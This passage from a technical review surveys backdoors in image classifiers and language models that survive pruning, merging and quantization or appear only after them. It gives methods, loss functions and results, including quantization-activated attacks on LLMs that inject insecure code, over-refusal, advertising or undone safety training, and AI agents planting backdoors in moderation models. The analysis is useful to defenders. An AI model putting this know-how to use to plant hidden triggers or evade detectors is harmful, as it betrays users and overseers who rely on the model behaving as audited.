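*RIBAC* (2022), by Phan, Shi and colleagues, considers an attacker who plants a backdoor while compressing a clean model for someone else. It compares this with the more obvious approach of training a backdoored model and then pruning it. The results below are for a CIFAR-10 image classifier.

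| Share of weights kept | Backdoor first, then prune: accuracy | Backdoor first, then prune: ASR | RIBAC: accuracy | RIBAC: ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 93.2% | 92.9% | 94.2% | 100% |
| 1 in 8 | 88.3% | 88.2% | 93.9% | 100% |
| 1 in 32 | 39.1% | 38.9% | 92.4% | 100% |

At the highest compression, the ordinary backdoor's success rate fell along with the model's accuracy. The attacker in this test wanted each image labeled as the class after its true one, so the backdoor could work only if the model still recognized the image. Pruning seems to have damaged the whole model, with no particular effect on the backdoor. With one weight in eight left, the model and the backdoor both still worked fairly well.

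RIBAC does better because it takes the backdoor into account when choosing which weights to keep. Magnitude pruning would discard a small weight even if the backdoor depended on it. RIBAC gives each weight a learned importance score that reflects both clean accuracy and attack success. It first learns these scores and a faint trigger pattern while leaving the weights unchanged. It then fixes which weights to keep and trains them while continuing to adjust the trigger.

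The attacker here does the pruning, so the attack is planned for only one transformation, which the attacker knows exactly. This is little evidence about whether the backdoor would survive if someone else later pruned the model by another method. The closest test used Fine-Pruning, a defense that removes neurons that are barely active on clean images. As Phan and colleagues removed more neurons, accuracy and attack success both fell, but attack success stayed higher throughout, so a user could not have pruned the backdoor away without first ruining the classifier.

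### Merging

Ordinary backdoors are less likely to survive merging. In *BadMerging*, Zhang, Chi and colleagues (2024) found that existing attacks that worked well in a single image classifier succeeded less than 20% of the time after that classifier was merged with others. This is because merging multiplies each model's weight changes by a coefficient, commonly 0.3. Suppose a triggered image is misclassified once the target label's score rises by 2, and the attacker's weight changes raise it by 4 at full strength. If the effect shrinks in proportion to the coefficient, merging at 0.3 raises the score by only 1.2, and the attack fails.

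BadMerging is designed to work at any merging coefficient. Zhang and colleagues observed that as the coefficient changes, the model's internal representation of an image moves between two extremes. If a triggered image gets the target label at both a small and a large coefficient, it should also get that label in between. When the coefficient is small, almost none of the attacker's weights remain, so the trigger must push the image toward the target label almost on its own, like an adversarial example. The attacker therefore optimizes the trigger as well as the weights, and trains the backdoor on blends of the two extreme representations.

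The attack can also affect tasks from other people's models in the merge. In one example, the attacker supplies a classifier of everyday objects and someone else supplies one for traffic signs. A trigger on a 120 km/h speed-limit sign makes the merged model classify the sign as a stop sign. The attacker may not know what the other models do, so they train with stand-in classes. A single malicious model produced success rates above 90% on both the attacker's own task and other people's, across several merging algorithms. All the models were image classifiers built on CLIP-like models, which match pictures with text.

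### Quantization

In *Quantization Blindspots*, Pandey and Ye (2025) tested whether a backdoor survives quantization when it wasn't designed to. They used BadNets to plant a backdoor in two image classifiers, with a small white square as the trigger, and then quantized the classifiers.

| Classifier | Measure | Full precision | 8-bit | 4-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Accuracy | 90.8% | 90.8% | 52.7% |
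| CIFAR-10 | ASR | 99.8% | 99.8% | 91.0% |
| Traffic signs | Accuracy | 96.0% | 96.0% | 95.6% |
| Traffic signs | ASR | 99.4% | 99.4% | 99.3% |

They also ran five backdoor detectors on each classifier. The detectors found the backdoor in two of ten tests at full precision and in none at 8 bits. Both detections came from Neural Cleanse. For each label, Neural Cleanse searches for the smallest patch that makes the model give every image that label, and an unusually small patch is a sign of a backdoor. In the full-precision CIFAR-10 classifier, the patch for the attacker's label had a size of 215.6, against a median of 282.1. In the 8-bit version, every label's patch had a size of 27.9, so the attacker's label did not stand out.

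Pandey and Ye suggest that rounding flattened the loss too much for the search to distinguish the labels. A simpler explanation may be that the detector had no usable gradient, as happened with many attacks on randomized defenses. The PyTorch function they used for 8-bit quantization normally converts fully connected layers and skips convolutions, which make up nearly all of this network. That would explain why accuracy and ASR are identical at full precision and 8 bits. If gradients also could not pass through the one converted layer, the search would have shrunk every patch to the same size regardless of the backdoor.

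The 4-bit test is better evidence of survival because Pandey and Ye rounded the convolutions too. The traffic-sign classifier kept its accuracy and its backdoor, and Neural Cleanse still detected the backdoor. They advise running detectors before quantizing. This makes sense for a persistent backdoor, but a transformation-activated attack would still be dormant at that point.

Backdoors made by editing a few weights directly have had more varied results. For *TrojanMaxxing* (2026), Dabholkar, Patel and colleagues had AI agents, running Claude Opus 5.5 or Claude Mythos 5.2, plant backdoors in models that process both images and text. The agents inspected the weights and edited less than 0.03% of them, without training, for under $30 per model. A faint pattern in the picture made moderation models rate unsafe images as safe, or made document-reading models answer "1337". Before quantization,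 the attacks succeeded 93–100% of the time for moderation and 78–100% for document reading.

The agents' two goals were a reliable trigger and unchanged behavior on clean images; they were not trying to make the backdoor survive quantization. Dabholkar and colleagues then quantized the edited models with a standard library and tested each on 50 samples. In the table, "clean agreement" is the share of clean inputs on which the edited model gave the same answer as the unedited model at the same precision.

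| Model | Agent | Backdoor at 4 bits | Clean agreement at 4 bits | Backdoor at 8 bits | Clean agreement at 8 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ShieldGemma 2 | Opus | 100% ASR | at least 98% | 100% ASR | 98% |
| ShieldGemma 2 | Mythos | rates everything safe | 62% | 3% ASR | 89% |
| QwenGuard | Opus | 0% ASR | 98% | lost | 0% |
| QwenGuard | Mythos | lost | 0% | lost | 5% |
| PaliGemma | Opus | 96% ASR | 74% | 0% ASR | 39% |
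| Qwen2-VL | Opus | 0% ASR | 78% | 0% ASR | 2% |

Dabholkar and colleagues conclude that quantization either leaves the backdoor intact or destroys the model's usefulness. Most of the results fit this conclusion, but 4-bit quantization removed the backdoor from the Opus-edited QwenGuard with almost no harm to its other answers. A model can also remain unsafe after the trigger stops producing the exact target output. In the 4-bit Qwen2-VL, the trigger no longer produced "1337" but still corrupted every answer.

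The unedited models worked at both precisions, so the edits must have caused the damage, possibly because some edited weights are very large. In the earlier example of a block containing 0.80, −0.30, 0.10 and 0.44, raising the first weight to 8.0 would also raise the scale to 8.0, and the other three weights would round to zero. Common 8-bit methods share one scale across a whole row of weights, while 4-bit methods use one for each small block, which could be why 8-bit quantization did more harm here. Unusual weights also make the edits easier to find. An AI auditor that could read the weights but not run the models flagged every backdoored model and no clean ones.

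In *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026), Tanveer reports that simulated 4-bit rounding removed the backdoors' exact target output from every model tested, which looks better for defenders. These backdoors were also sparse edits, but the method used gradients to choose which weights to change. In the language model Phi-2, changing about 0.0002% of the weights was enough to make a trigger produce the text "PWNED".

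However, only three of the six models that Tanveer rounded had produced the target beforehand: Phi-2, Llama-3.2-3B and Phi-4-mini. None of those three produced it after 8-bit rounding either, although Phi-2's score corresponds to getting two-thirds of the target's tokens right. Tanveer stresses that the rounding only imitated quantization and did not test GPTQ, AWQ or GGUF. It used one scale for each weight matrix, which is coarser than the small blocks of common 4-bit methods. The experiment also did not establish that the rounded models were still useful, so the target may have vanished because the model broke. It does not cover an attacker who prepares for quantization.

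The difference from the BadNets classifiers may be due to how the attacker made the backdoor. The CIFAR-10 classifier learned its trigger from about 5,000 poisoned images and only had to output one of ten labels. Phi-2's backdoor came from a tiny edit and had to produce an exact sequence of tokens, which leaves much less room for error.

### More than one kind of change

In several of these experiments, a single model's backdoor survived different transformations of the same kind. The ShieldGemma model edited by Opus kept its backdoor when quantized to either 4 or 8 bits, and BadMerging worked with several merging algorithms. RIBAC's backdoor survived further pruning after the attacker had already pruned the model.

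There is much less evidence that a backdoor can survive several kinds of modification. Tanveer applied pruning and simulated quantization to the same backdoored Phi-2. The exact target survived when 1% of the rows in selected weight matrices were removed, but not when 5% were removed or under simulated quantization. The evidence for fine-tuning and merging comes from other models with other backdoors. None of these experiments shows a single model keeping its backdoor through quantization, pruning, fine-tuning and merging.

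An attacker can't assume that a backdoor protected against one transformation will survive another, or several in sequence. Embedding surgery protects a trigger from fine-tuning by making a large change to its vector, but a merge with a coefficient of 0.3 would keep only 30% of that change. Users also commonly fine-tune a model and then quantize it, and a backdoor that survives each step separately may not survive both.

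## Image classifiers whose backdoors appear after compression

A good enough detector might find a persistent backdoor in the published file, so Tian, Suya and colleagues proposed keeping the backdoor dormant until the user compresses the model (*Stealthy Backdoors as Compression Artifacts*, 2021). They assumed that the model repository screens uploads for backdoors, while the developer who compresses the model checks only its accuracy.

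### Training against several pruned copies

The trigger in their attack is a small white square. Before compression, the classifier should label every image correctly, with or without the square. After compression, it should still label ordinary images correctly but give any image with the square the attacker's chosen label. At each training step, the attacker makes n compressed copies of the current model and minimizes the errors of all the versions together:

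$$\ell(f(x),y)+\ell(f(x_{tr}),y)+\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big[\ell(\hat f_i(x),y)+\ell(\hat f_i(x_{tr}),t)\Big]$$

Here f is the full-size model, f̂ᵢ is a compressed copy, x is an image with true label y, x_tr is the same image with the trigger, and t is the attacker's label. The loss ℓ is low when the model gives the stated label. (The constants that weight the terms are left out.)

The pruning in these experiments removes whole filters, which are groups of weights that each respond to one visual pattern. The user sets an overall pruning rate, and an automatic tool sets the rate for each layer. An attacker who knows the overall rate still has to predict the layer rates. The attacker runs the tool on a clean model of the same design, trains the backdoored model against the resulting rates, and repeats the process if the tool produces different rates for the finished model.

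An attacker who doesn't know the overall pruning rate trains against three pruned copies of the model at every step. For example, an attacker who expects a rate between 30% and 50% prunes one copy at 30%, one at 50%, and one at a random rate in between.

When the attacker knew that the user would prune 30%, the average attack success rate (ASR) ranged from 89.5% to 99.4% across three network designs and two datasets, CIFAR-10 and German traffic signs. The attack for unknown rates did almost as well, with an ASR above 89% throughout the expected range, except for one traffic-sign classifier at 30%, where it was 65%. Backdoors trained only for 30% pruning often weakened quickly at other rates.

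The attack also worked when the user's tool ranked filters by a different measure of size than the attacker used. This is only a mild test of whether the attack survives an unseen method, because both measures will usually rank the same filters as smallest.

In 8-bit quantization, the user's software rounds both the weights and the signals passing between layers, and it uses calibration images to set the scale for the signals. The attacker doesn't know which images the user will choose, so Tian and colleagues simulated only the rounding of the weights so that the attack wouldn't depend on them. ASR averaged 74–99.9% when the user calibrated with training images, and 56–99% with unrelated photographs of house numbers. Some results varied widely between runs, including one average of 80% with a standard deviation of 37 points.

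Simulating the user's quantization more closely during training sometimes made the attack less successful. Users quantize every layer, but the attack success rate on one CIFAR-10 network was 42% when the attacker trained against copies with every layer quantized, and 99% when the attacker quantized only the later layers during training.

The full-size models were much harder to detect than ordinary backdoored ones, partly because the attacker trained them to imitate a clean model's outputs. With its threshold set to flag at most one clean model in ten, Neural Cleanse caught 87% of ordinary backdoored classifiers, 28% of the pruning-activated ones and 17% of the quantization-activated ones. Once the CIFAR-10 classifiers had been pruned, Neural Cleanse distinguished backdoored from clean ones fairly well in five of six tests. Tian and colleagues didn't run it on quantized classifiers, because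 rounding removes the gradients it needs.

### One model for several bit-widths

Hong, Panaitescu and colleagues (2021), in *Qu-ANTI-zation*, trained one model to turn malicious at several levels of precision. Without its weighting constants, their backdoor loss is

$$\ell(f(x),y)+\sum_{i\in B}\Big[\ell(f(x_{tr}),y)+\ell(Q_i(x_{tr}),t)\Big]$$

where B is a set of bit-widths, such as 8, 7, 6 and 5, and Qᵢ is the model quantized to i bits. The first two losses keep the full-precision model correct on clean and triggered images. The last is low when the quantized model gives triggered images the attacker's label. Unlike the loss used by Tian and colleagues, this one has no term for the quantized model's accuracy on clean images.

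Rounding is hard to train through because a tiny change to a weight usually doesn't change its rounded value, so the gradient is zero. Both attacks use a technique from quantization-aware training, which trains models to work well at low precision. They round the weights when computing outputs but treat rounding as if it did nothing when computing gradients.

The table compares the attack with an ordinary backdoor on CIFAR-10. Each cell gives accuracy on clean images, then ASR. A trigger with no effect would have an ASR of about 10%, since a tenth of the test images already belong to the target class.

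| Network | Backdoor | 32-bit | 8-bit | 4-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | Ordinary | 83.2% / 98.5% | 83.2% / 98.7% | 72.9% / 12.2% |
| AlexNet | Quantization-activated | 83.5% / 9.6% | 82.4% / 95.9% | 76.7% / 94.2% |
| VGG16 | Ordinary | 83.8% / 96.2% | 83.7% / 96.1% | 72.7% / 88.3% |
| VGG16 | Quantization-activated | 85.7% / 29.3% | 85.7% / 30.8% | 81.6% / 96.2% |
| ResNet18 | Ordinary | 91.7% / 98.3% | 91.5% / 97.5% | 75.4% / 34.9% |
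| ResNet18 | Quantization-activated | 93.3% / 11.3% | 91.4% / 99.2% | 88.6% / 100% |
| MobileNetV2 | Ordinary | 88.9% / 97.7% | 70.8% / 99.5% | 15.2% / 94.3% |
| MobileNetV2 | Quantization-activated | 92.3% / 9.2% | 91.2% / 96.6% | 79.8% / 99.9% |

Three of the four attacked networks switched from harmless to malicious at 8 bits. VGG16 did so only at 4 bits, and its backdoor wasn't fully dormant before that. The ordinary backdoor largely disappeared from AlexNet and ResNet18 at 4 bits, although both networks still classified about three-quarters of clean images correctly.

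Checking accuracy after quantization would not have exposed the attack. At 4 bits, all four attacked networks were more accurate than clean networks of the same design. For example, the clean ResNet18 scored 84.7% and the attacked version scored 88.6%.

The same method can serve other goals, such as making a model fail once it is quantized. In one such attack, ResNet18's accuracy fell from 93.2% to 10.0%, the level of random guessing, at every precision from 8 bits down to 4. Training a model to be sensitive to weight changes in general, rather than to the particular changes that rounding makes, was far less effective. AlexNet trained that way still had 82.4% accuracy at 8 bits, compared with 22.3% under the targeted training.

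### Quantization methods the attacker did not train on

Quantization software can use one scale for a whole layer or a separate scale for each filter. Hong and colleagues tested how this choice affects the attack that destroys accuracy. When the attacker trained with one scale per layer and the user quantized with one per filter, the attack failed at 8 bits on three of four networks. ResNet18 kept its full 93.2% accuracy. Training with a scale per filter worked against both choices at 8 bits but was less effective at some other bit widths. When the user quantized ResNet18 with one scale per layer, its accuracy was about 10% at 8 and 6 bits but 78.7% at 7 bits.

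They also tried three methods designed to reduce quantization error. With OCS, which deals with unusually large weights, the backdoor in ResNet18 had an ASR of about 99% at 8 bits. With OMSE, which chooses scales to minimize the error, ASR fell to about 25%, but it was 88% without the step that clips extreme signals between layers. The backdoor may therefore depend on those signals. For ACIQ, which also clips them, the main text gives an ASR of about 99% at 8 bits, but an appendix gives 12%. The paper's claim that one compromised model defeats multiple quantization schemes is therefore better supported for the attack on accuracy than for the backdoor.

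Fine-tuning the whole network removed ResNet18's backdoor, but random noise as large as the rounding errors did not. Fine-tuning only part of a network was less reliable. Hong and colleagues took a ResNet18 trained to fail when quantized and retrained its last layer for a new task. Quantizing it still cut its accuracy from about 74% to 20–24%, whereas a network that started clean had 71% accuracy at 4 bits. After the same steps, a backdoored network gave 70% of images containing the trigger a single label, but not the one the attacker had chosen.

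### The 2026 replication

Evans and Tanner (2026) repeated both kinds of attack in *Theory of Minimal Weight Perturbations in Deep Networks*. They trained their control model to show the backdoor at full precision and at every compression level the attacker planned for, which makes it a persistent backdoor prepared for the transformation. At 4 bits, the control ResNet18 had an ASR of 99.9%, compared with 34.9% for the ordinary backdoor in the 2021 study. Training on quantized copies probably explains much of the difference, though the setups also differed in other ways.

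The quantization-activated models gave results close to the originals. On CIFAR-10, ASR was 11–24% at full precision and 78–100% at 4 bits. At 8 bits it was 86–100% for three networks, but VGG16's backdoor again stayed dormant, with an ASR of 12.8%. 8-bit rounding can still change VGG16 enough to matter, since the 2021 attack on accuracy had reduced the same design's accuracy to 19.4% at 8 bits. Tian and colleagues had also activated a backdoor in a more accurate version of VGG16 at 8 bits, with an ASR of 99.7%. The training method therefore seems to have failed to find a solution that existed.

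The pruning results show the same weakness in an attack that sums its losses over several transformations. Evans and Tanner trained each CIFAR-10 network against magnitude pruning at 10%, 20% and 50%. VGG16's backdoor worked at all three rates, but MobileNetV2's had an ASR of 14% at 10% pruning, 16% at 20% and 95% at 50%. Even a transformation the attacker had simulated did not always activate the backdoor.

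They also introduced low-rank approximation as a new way to activate the backdoor. This method breaks a weight matrix into components ordered by size and discards the smallest. The final layer of a CIFAR-10 classifier has ten components. Keeping only the largest eight raised the attack success rate from about 10% to 95–98% across four networks, with little loss of accuracy.

For one triggered image, the full model's margin (the true label's lead over the highest-scoring wrong label) was 8.21. The smallest component of the final layer's matrix added 16.74 to the margin, so removing that component lowered the margin to −8.53 and flipped the label. For a clean image, the same step lowered the margin only from 19.24 to 14.90. In effect, the attacker had used the part of the matrix that compression discards to store a correction that hid the backdoor.

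### The smallest weight change that can alter an output

Evans and Tanner also calculated how much the weights must change before a network can give a different answer. They measured this change as the square root of the sum of the squared changes to individual weights.

For one layer and one input, the smallest weight change that produces a required change d in the layer's output has size ‖d‖/‖z‖, where z is the list of signals entering the layer. Suppose the signals entering the final layer are 3 and 4, and label A scores 2 points more than label B. The smallest change that produces a tie lowers A's score by 1 and raises B's by 1. It changes A's two weights by −0.12 and −0.16, and B's by +0.12 and +0.16, for a total size of about 0.28.

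The exact formula requires the later layers to be reversible near the input in question. A looser bound covers other networks and changes to many layers at once. The label can change only if

$$\|\Delta\theta\|_2 \;\ge\; \frac{\gamma(x)}{\sqrt{2}\,L}$$

where Δθ is the change in the weights, γ(x) is the margin for image x, and L is the most that the outputs can move per unit of change in the weights. Below this threshold, no transformation can activate a backdoor on that image. It makes no difference whether the attacker simulated the transformation, or whether it is quantization, pruning or something new. The attacker can lower the threshold, however, by training the model to have small margins on triggered images or to be very sensitive to changes in its weights.

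In practice the threshold can be very low. For one image and a pruning-activated ResNet18, the margin was 2.55 and the estimate of L was about 564, which gives a threshold of about 0.0032. Pruning 10% of the weights kept the change below the threshold because those weights were already almost zero. The label didn't change until 17% of the weights were pruned, when the change in the weights was nearly 30 times the threshold.

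The bound is much less useful for quantization, which changes nearly every weight. A change of 0.0032 spread evenly over ResNet18's roughly 11 million weights is about one millionth per weight. 8-bit rounding typically moves a weight by about 0.0002 in a layer whose largest weight is 0.1, which is about 200 times as much. The bound therefore can't rule out an attack activated by ordinary 8-bit quantization of this model, even though it barely affects a clean model's accuracy.

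Two problems also make the bound hard to use as a guarantee. Evans and Tanner estimated L from the network's behavior very close to its current weights, and L could be larger further away. The threshold also applies to one image at a time, so a defender would need an image with the trigger to check for a backdoor. A defender who had one could run it through the compressed model instead.

### Questions left open by the image experiments

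Each attack prepared a model for one kind of compression. None of the three studies checked whether pruning would also activate a backdoor designed for quantization, or the reverse. They therefore left open whether a single model could hold a backdoor that any common kind of compression would activate.

It was also unclear how well the method would work on language models, which produce long texts instead of choosing from a fixed list of labels. Evans and Tanner's evidence is mixed. Their attack on RoBERTa, a small language model, appears to work almost perfectly, but the paper reports identical figures for pruning and low-rank approximation, so at least one set is probably a mistake. In the larger Phi-2, a pruning-activated backdoor already worked on 32% of triggered questions before pruning. Removing 20% of the weights raised that to over 99% but cut accuracy on ordinary questions from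 90% to 64.5%, while the control model still scored 88.5%. That drop would have given a user good reason to reject the pruned model, even without suspecting an attack.

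## Language models that turn malicious under many quantization methods

In their 2024 attack on language models, Egashira and colleagues first made a model that was malicious at every precision, then removed the malicious behavior from the full-precision version without changing the quantized one. Ma and colleagues had developed this approach for small image classifiers. Other attacks on image classifiers had trained the two versions together, which Ma and colleagues argued was unstable and often produced a weak attack.

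### Changing a model without changing its quantized version

The attacker first fine-tunes an ordinary language model on examples of the behavior they want, while also training on a clean objective that keeps the model useful. Dardini and colleagues, who use the same procedure, give the example of a translation model trained to render "friendly forces" as "hostile forces". Like an ordinary backdoor, the behavior usually survives quantization.

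Next, the attacker calculates how far each weight can move without changing the quantized model. The attack's three targets, LLM.int8(), NF4 and FP4, round each weight to the nearest of the values s·α₁, s·α₂ and so on, where s is the block's scale (its largest absolute value) and the αs are the method's fixed list. A weight w that rounds to s·αⱼ will keep doing so as long as

$$s\,m_{j-1} < w < s\,m_j$$

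where mⱼ is the midpoint between αⱼ and the next value in the list. This interval extends halfway to the next allowed value on each side. The attacker does not change the largest weight in each block, because that would change s and shift all the other intervals.

Finally, the attacker trains the full-precision model on clean data to remove the malicious behavior. After each step, they move any weight that has left its interval back to the nearest point inside. This procedure is called projected gradient descent, and it is also used to produce adversarial images. Because every weight stays in its interval, the full-precision model still quantizes to exactly the same malicious model.

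The calculation does not guarantee that the intervals leave enough room to remove the behavior, so Egashira and colleagues tested this. They trained StarCoder-1b, a small model for writing code, to produce insecure code and then repaired it. With the intervals, the repaired model wrote secure code at least 53.2 percentage points more often in full precision than after any of the three quantization methods. Without the intervals, the repair also fixed the quantized versions, so the gap disappeared. Enforcing the intervals added only 18 minutes to a 66-minute repair. Adding a training penalty from the earlier work on image classifiers widened the gap by 3.7 percentage points but lengthened the repair to 41 hours.

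### Covering three methods at once

The user might choose any of the three methods, so the attacker calculates an interval for each and keeps the weight inside all three. In the earlier example block, the scale was 0.80, so the weight 0.44 becomes 0.55 when divided by the scale. The table shows what happens to this weight with the real lists of allowed values.

| Method | 0.55 rounds to | Neighboring values | Interval for the weight | Width |
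|---|---|---|---|---|
| NF4 | 0.563 | 0.441 and 0.723 | 0.401 to 0.514 | 0.113 |
| FP4 | 0.500 | 0.333 and 0.667 | 0.333 to 0.467 | 0.133 |
| LLM.int8() | 0.551 | 0.543 and 0.559 | 0.438 to 0.444 | 0.006 |
| NF4 and FP4 | | | 0.401 to 0.467 | 0.065 |
| All three | | | 0.438 to 0.444 | 0.006 |

An attacker targeting only NF4 could move this weight anywhere between 0.401 and 0.514. Targeting FP4 as well rules out values above 0.467, which leaves a little over half the range. Adding LLM.int8() as a third target, which has about 250 allowed values instead of 16, leaves about one-eighteenth of it.

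The shared interval contains the weight's current value, since each separate interval does. Adding a method can shrink the shared interval but never widen it, and the method with the finest steps usually sets the limit. The example gives all three methods the same scale, but LLM.int8() normally uses one scale for a whole row of weights, which makes its steps somewhat larger. The difference between methods is similar in real models. In Qwen2.5-3B, *Mind the Gap* measured an average interval of 0.0070 for NF4 and 0.00068 for LLM.int8().

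The attack worked even with this little room. Each row in the table below is a single attacked model prepared for all three methods. "Secure code" is the share of code completions in which an automatic checker found no vulnerability. A successful attack gives a low number in the "Secure code" rows and a high number in the others.

| Behavior measured | Model | Unattacked | Attacked, full precision | LLM.int8() | FP4 | NF4 |
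|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secure code | StarCoder-3b | 70.5% | 82.6% | 2.8% | 7.2% | 5.6% |
| Secure code | Phi-2 | 78.2% | 98.0% | 18.5% | 17.9% | 22.2% |
| Refuses harmless requests | Gemma-2b | 0.2% | 0.7% | 25.9% | 39.1% | 30.5% |
| Mentions McDonald's | Gemma-2b | 0% | 0.1% | 74.5% | 74.7% | 65.9% |
| Mentions McDonald's | Phi-3-mini | 0.1% | 0.3% | 72.3% | 46.7% | 51.2% |

The guarantee covers the three methods equally, so the differences between them reflect how well the malicious behavior survives rounding. Phi-3-mini's developers had given it extra safety training, but that did not protect it.

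In full precision, the two attacked coding models wrote secure code more often than the originals, because the attacker had repaired them with a method for improving code security. Someone choosing a model for security would therefore have had a reason to prefer the attacked ones. The tests covered only four kinds of Python vulnerability, all of which the attacker had used in training, so they do not show how insecure the quantized models' code would be in general.

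Some models let the attacker change the weights more than others. Phi-2's weights are larger on average than StarCoder-1b's, and its intervals are almost twice as wide. The largest gap in code security between full precision and a quantized version was 80.1 points for Phi-2 and 56.3 for StarCoder-1b. Two models are weak evidence that larger weights help the attacker, but the formula supports the idea, because a single large weight raises the scale of its block and so widens the interval of every other weight in it.

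### Why GGUF formats broke the method

The interval calculation works because the scale comes from one weight, which the attacker can freeze. K-quants, the most widely used GGUF formats, set their scales differently. *Mind the Gap*, which presents the 2025 attack on these formats, reports more than 70,000 shared k-quant models and over 100 million downloads.

K-quants use between 2 and 6 bits per weight. For each group of 16 or 32 weights, the software tries several scales. It rounds the weights with each one, then calculates the scale that best fits the rounded values. Some formats also fit an offset to add to every weight in the group. The software then quantizes the scales, in batches that cover 256 weights.

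Suppose the software has rounded 0.80, −0.30, 0.10 and 0.44 to 1, −0.5, 0 and 0.5 times the scale. The scale that gives the smallest total squared error is 0.78. If the attacker lowers 0.44 to 0.30, the best scale drops to about 0.73, and every weight that wasn't rounded to 0 gets a new quantized value. If the largest weight set the scale, the same change would leave all the quantized values as they were. In a k-quant, how far one weight can move without changing the quantized values depends on all the other weights in the group, so the attacker can't calculate exact intervals one weight at a time.

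*Mind the Gap* replaces the exact interval with the range between a weight's original value and its quantized value. In the example, 0.44 becomes 0.39 after quantization, so the attacker may lower the weight as far as 0.39 but may not raise it. Moving a weight toward the value it rounds to reduces the quantization error, so the software will probably round it the same way again, though a shift in the scale could still change the result.

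To make such shifts less likely, the attacker freezes the largest and smallest weights in each group, along with the groups that determine how the software quantizes the scales. This leaves about 75–82% of the weights free to change. Freezing was essential for some formats. With Llama-3.1-8B and the 4-bit format Q4_K_M, the quantized model mentioned McDonald's in 4.7% of answers without freezing and in 78.1% with both kinds.

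The error-based ranges are about a quarter to a third as wide as exact intervals, judging by the simpler quantization methods for which both are available. The narrower ranges make the repair less effective. When the target was LLM.int8() on Qwen2.5-3B, the repaired full-precision model wrote secure code 87.9% of the time with exact intervals and 73.5% with error-based ones. That was still above the unattacked model's 69.3%, so the result would not have looked suspicious.

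### Nine formats in one model

Error-based ranges can conflict when the attacker wants to cover several formats. Each range starts at the weight's current value and extends in only one direction. If one format rounds 0.44 down to 0.39 and another rounds it up to 0.46, the ranges overlap only at 0.44, so the attacker can't change the weight.

*Mind the Gap* therefore widens the narrower ranges. The attacker sets a minimum width, which is a fraction of the widest range in the group. A range at least that wide stays as it is. If a range is at least half the minimum width, the attacker extends it in the opposite direction until it reaches the minimum. Anything narrower becomes a range of the minimum width centered on the weight. With a minimum of 0.06, the two ranges in the example become 0.39 to 0.45 and 0.41 to 0.47, so the weight can now move between 0.41 and 0.45. Widening gives the repair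 more freedom but also makes it more likely that some weights will round differently.

The experiments covered nine k-quant formats, which are different mixtures of five basic quantizers, so the attacker has to combine at most five ranges per weight. For each behavior, a single Llama-3.1-8B model turned malicious under all nine formats. Compared with full precision, quantization lowered the rate of secure code by up to 88.7 points, raised mentions of McDonald's by up to 85.0 points, and raised refusals of harmless requests by up to 30.1 points.

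Those figures are for the most affected format in each case. In the least affected formats, the full results table lists changes of 55.6, 23.0 and 19.5 points, though the paper's text gives 53.2 as the smallest change for secure code. The next table compares models prepared for one format with models prepared for all nine. In full precision, all of these models wrote secure code at least 99.7% of the time, mentioned McDonald's in under 1% of answers, and refused fewer than 2% of requests.

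| Format | Secure code, one target | Secure code, nine targets | McDonald's, one target | McDonald's, nine targets | Refusals, one target | Refusals, nine targets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q2_K | 19.9% | 23.1% | 48.5% | 25.1% | 29.3% | 26.6% |
| Q3_K_M | 13.5% | 27.3% | 78.1% | 57.9% | 25.3% | 24.6% |
| Q4_K_M | 20.0% | 36.1% | 86.9% | 77.1% | 24.2% | 23.4% |
| Q5_K_M | 17.9% | 32.6% | 84.6% | 82.7% | 21.7% | 22.1% |
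| Q6_K | 19.0% | 30.8% | 80.5% | 55.9% | 25.9% | 23.5% |

Covering more formats weakened the code attack in every row and roughly halved the McDonald's rate at 2 bits, but had almost no effect on refusals. This is a small loss for an attacker who doesn't know which format a user will download.

The method can also undo a model's safety training. *Mind the Gap* attacked Llama-3.2-1B, targeting only Q4_K_M quantization. The attacked model complied with 4.3% of harmful requests at full precision and 92.0% after quantization. The original model complied with 20.0% at full precision, so the attacked model looked safer before quantization, as it did with secure code.

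*Mind the Gap* concludes that a quantization method's complexity alone does not protect its users. The k-quant results support this, but the paper's results for two other methods are less clear. Those tests used Qwen2.5-1.5B at 4 bits, with a separate model prepared for each method.

| Quantization method | Secure code, full precision | Secure code, quantized | McDonald's, full precision | McDonald's, quantized |
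|---|---|---|---|---|
| GGUF | 89.2% | 12.5% | 0.3% | 40.2% |
| HQQ | 88.4% | 13.0% | 0.1% | 1.3% |
| GPTQ | 96.0% | 42.6% | 0.5% | 1.1% |

HQQ, unlike GPTQ, uses no calibration data. The code attack worked on both methods, though less well on GPTQ, and the McDonald's attack failed on both. GPTQ is particularly hard to attack this way because it rounds a weight matrix one column at a time and adjusts the remaining columns to compensate for the error, so a small change in an early column can alter how later columns round. In 2025, a quantization method's complexity still gave some protection against attacks that had to predict how individual weights would round.

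### Outliers that erase their neighbors

*Widening the Gap* (Zhan, Egashira and colleagues, 2026) presents an attack that doesn't need such predictions. The attack inserts a few very large weights, called outliers, and relies on quantization to erase the ordinary weights around them.

A 4-bit format can store each weight as a whole number of steps from −7 to 7, where each step is one-seventh of the largest weight in the block.

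| Block | Step | After quantization |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02, 0.05, −0.04, 0.06 | 0.0086 | 0.017, 0.051, −0.043, 0.060 |
| 4.00, 0.05, −0.04, 0.06 | 0.57 | 4.00, 0, 0, 0 |

In the first block, every weight stays close to its original value. In the second, the outlier raises the step to about 0.57, so any weight within half a step of zero, between about −0.29 and 0.29, rounds to zero. The attacker therefore doesn't need to know the exact values of the small weights or keep them within narrow intervals.

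The attack uses this to switch off one part of the model. In *ReQOR* (Seo, Park and Park, 2026), the attacker trains one module to suppress a malicious behavior that the rest of the model has learned, and places the outliers in one of that module's weight matrices. In full precision, the module suppresses the behavior. Quantization disables the module, so the behavior appears. The low-rank attack on image classifiers hid its backdoor in a similar way.

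GGUF's I-quants, AWQ and GPTQ all use calibration data, but they still have to represent a block of weights with a shared scale and a small set of values. With sixteen values, no ordinary scale can represent both 4.0 and 0.05 accurately. A smaller scale would preserve the small weights but reduce the 4.0 to a fraction of its size, which would usually be a much larger error than losing the small weights.

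The differences between these methods don't change this. AWQ enlarges the weights that matter most for the model's internal signals before rounding them, but doubling a weight from 0.05 to 0.10 still leaves it well below 0.29. GPTQ can adjust the remaining weights to compensate for an error, but it must round them with the same coarse step. *Widening the Gap* reports high success rates on all three methods in three attack scenarios, where earlier attacks had failed.

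Seo and colleagues reran the attack with its original code, but only on the three simpler quantization methods. They prepared one model for each behavior and quantized it with each method.

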